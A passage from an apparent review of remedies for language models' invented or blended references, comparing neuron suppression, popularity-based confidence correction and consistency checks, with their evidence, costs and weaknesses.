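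### Suppressing neurons linked to false references

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce errors from inside the model. For each reference that Qwen2.5-32B had generated, they measured how much each of about 1.77 million neurons contributed to its layer's output while the model processed a given field. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these measurements whether the field was wrong. They repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that were selected in more than 60% of the fits and whose activity correlated with errors. The number of neurons kept ranged from 30 for DOIs to 224 for titles.

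Next, they set those neurons' activity to zero and had the model write new references. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Each row shows accuracy on the field whose neurons they set to zero.

| Field | Unmodified model | Selected neurons suppressed | Random neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
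| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Suppressing the selected neurons raises average accuracy by only 1.0 point over the unmodified model, because accuracy improves for titles and authors but falls for years and venues. The average advantage over random suppression is larger, at 8.6 points. The fields also affect one another, as suppressing the author neurons lowered title accuracy from 76.3% to 69.1%.

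The test had only about 100 references in each condition, so a gain of six points is about six references. The comparison with random suppression gave p = 0.062, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The statistical test could not have given a lower value even if the effect was real, because one field was tied and only four were left to compare.

Chen and colleagues consider amplification their clearest evidence that the neurons cause errors. Multiplying the activity of the selected neurons by four reduced accuracy in all five fields, and title accuracy fell to 4.7%. But the control experiment only silenced random neurons, so we can't tell how much amplifying them would have reduced accuracy.

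The model also chose which papers to cite. Suppressing neurons may have led it to choose better-known papers, which would raise accuracy without restoring any forgotten detail. Asking for the same papers before and after suppression would settle this.

### Correcting confidence with popularity

Ni and colleagues left the answers unchanged and tried to make the model's confidence more realistic. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. They then trained a small network to estimate whether the answer was right from that confidence, the popularity of the question's subject and of the answer, and how often the two appear together in Wikipedia.

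Across six models and the questions about films, songs and birthplaces, a correction that used popularity lowered average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254. A standard correction that used only the original confidence achieved most of that drop, lowering the average to 0.305.

Popularity helped more in telling right answers from wrong ones. A cut-off on the original confidence classified 77.1% of answers correctly, and the standard correction did not change this. Adding the popularity measures raised the figure to 83.7%. It rose from 81.9% to 91.4% for films, but only from 68.7% to 71.8% for birthplaces.

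Co-occurrence was the most useful of the popularity measures, but it is poorly suited to catching blends. Right answers usually share more documents with the subject than wrong ones do. In ChatGPT's answers about films, right directors shared a median of nine documents with the film, and wrong ones shared two. A wrong name that rarely appears with the film will therefore look suspicious, but a producer who often appears with it may look correct. The correction should work better on guesses than on substitutions from close neighbors, though Ni and colleagues did not compare the two.

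### Consistency checks and stable errors

Another way to catch errors is to ask the model about the same reference repeatedly. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2024), Agrawal, Suzgun, Mackey and Kalai had a model produce a reference, then asked it several times, in separate conversations, who wrote it. If the reference is invented, the model is likely to name different people each time. The two-answer method that Kalai and colleagues tested on GPT-5 in 2026 is a simpler version of this approach.

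If a model guesses evenly among 20 names, two answers agree 5% of the time. But in the earlier example, where the model has no exact memory of Tay's authorship and a strong neighbor gives "Kaplan" an 84% chance, both answers will be "Kaplan" about 71% of the time. The model would then pass the check because of the same association that caused the error.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence that this happens. One method they compared with CoDA had the model write several answers and choose the most consistent. On the overshadowing tasks, this method lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.4 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it reinforces the bias toward popular knowledge. Most of the drops are small, but a drop is what one would expect if the wrong answers are stable.

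Invented package names give a stronger reason for caution, although they are not necessarily blends. Many of them came back in all ten further attempts, so they would have passed a check for agreement.

Sampling more answers doesn't necessarily help much, even on ordinary questions. Ni and colleagues sampled ten further answers per question (three for ChatGPT) and measured how well the answers agreed. This method correctly classified 76.7% of answers as right or wrong, no better than the 77.1% they got from the probability of a single answer.

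Reversing the question might catch some stable blends. A model that credits Tay's paper to Kaplan may still leave it out when asked to list Kaplan's papers. This check is untested, and it would also flag some correct attributions, because models can often retrieve a fact in only one direction.

### Costs and what remains unmeasured

Anyone can check a reference against an official record, but only people with access to the model's weights can suppress its neurons.

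| Remedy | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| clibib | An identifier or title, and an official record | In the single-stage test, 11% of lookups found nothing, rising to 18% for papers on artificial intelligence |
| Lookup memory | Marking facts throughout the training text and training a new model | The model sometimes fails to look up a fact, and forcing it to do so raised scores by up to 9.3 points |
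| CoDA | The model's token probabilities and extra runs with tokens hidden | It can only recover a fact that the weights already hold |
| Neuron suppression | Access to the weights and a large set of checked references | Nobody has tested its effect on the model's other abilities |
| Popularity correction | Co-occurrence counts and answers already marked right or wrong | The gain in sorting answers shrank to 0.8 points on a type of question it was not trained on |
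| Consistency check | Several answers to every question | It approves errors that the model repeats |

Official records are the best choice for references because they hold the correct details and a program can copy them. The other methods matter more for facts that official records don't list.

Rao and Callison-Burch came closest to measuring the effect on blends, because they reported corrections of substituted values separately. But that category is unreliable, since a person who rechecked 98 values labeled as substituted across all their experiments agreed with only 69 of the labels. The category also does not show whether the wrong value came from a close neighbor of the right paper.

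Zhang and colleagues knew the popular wrong answer to each overshadowed question in advance, so they had an even better opportunity to measure how CoDA changed the frequency of that answer. But they reported only the share of correct answers.

No study seems to have counted how many wrong answers match a neighbor list before and after a remedy. Such a count could change how effective a remedy appears. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 45 of them from close neighbors, and a consistency check removes 40 of the 100 but only 5 of the 45. Total errors fall by 40%, but two-thirds of the remaining errors come from close neighbors.
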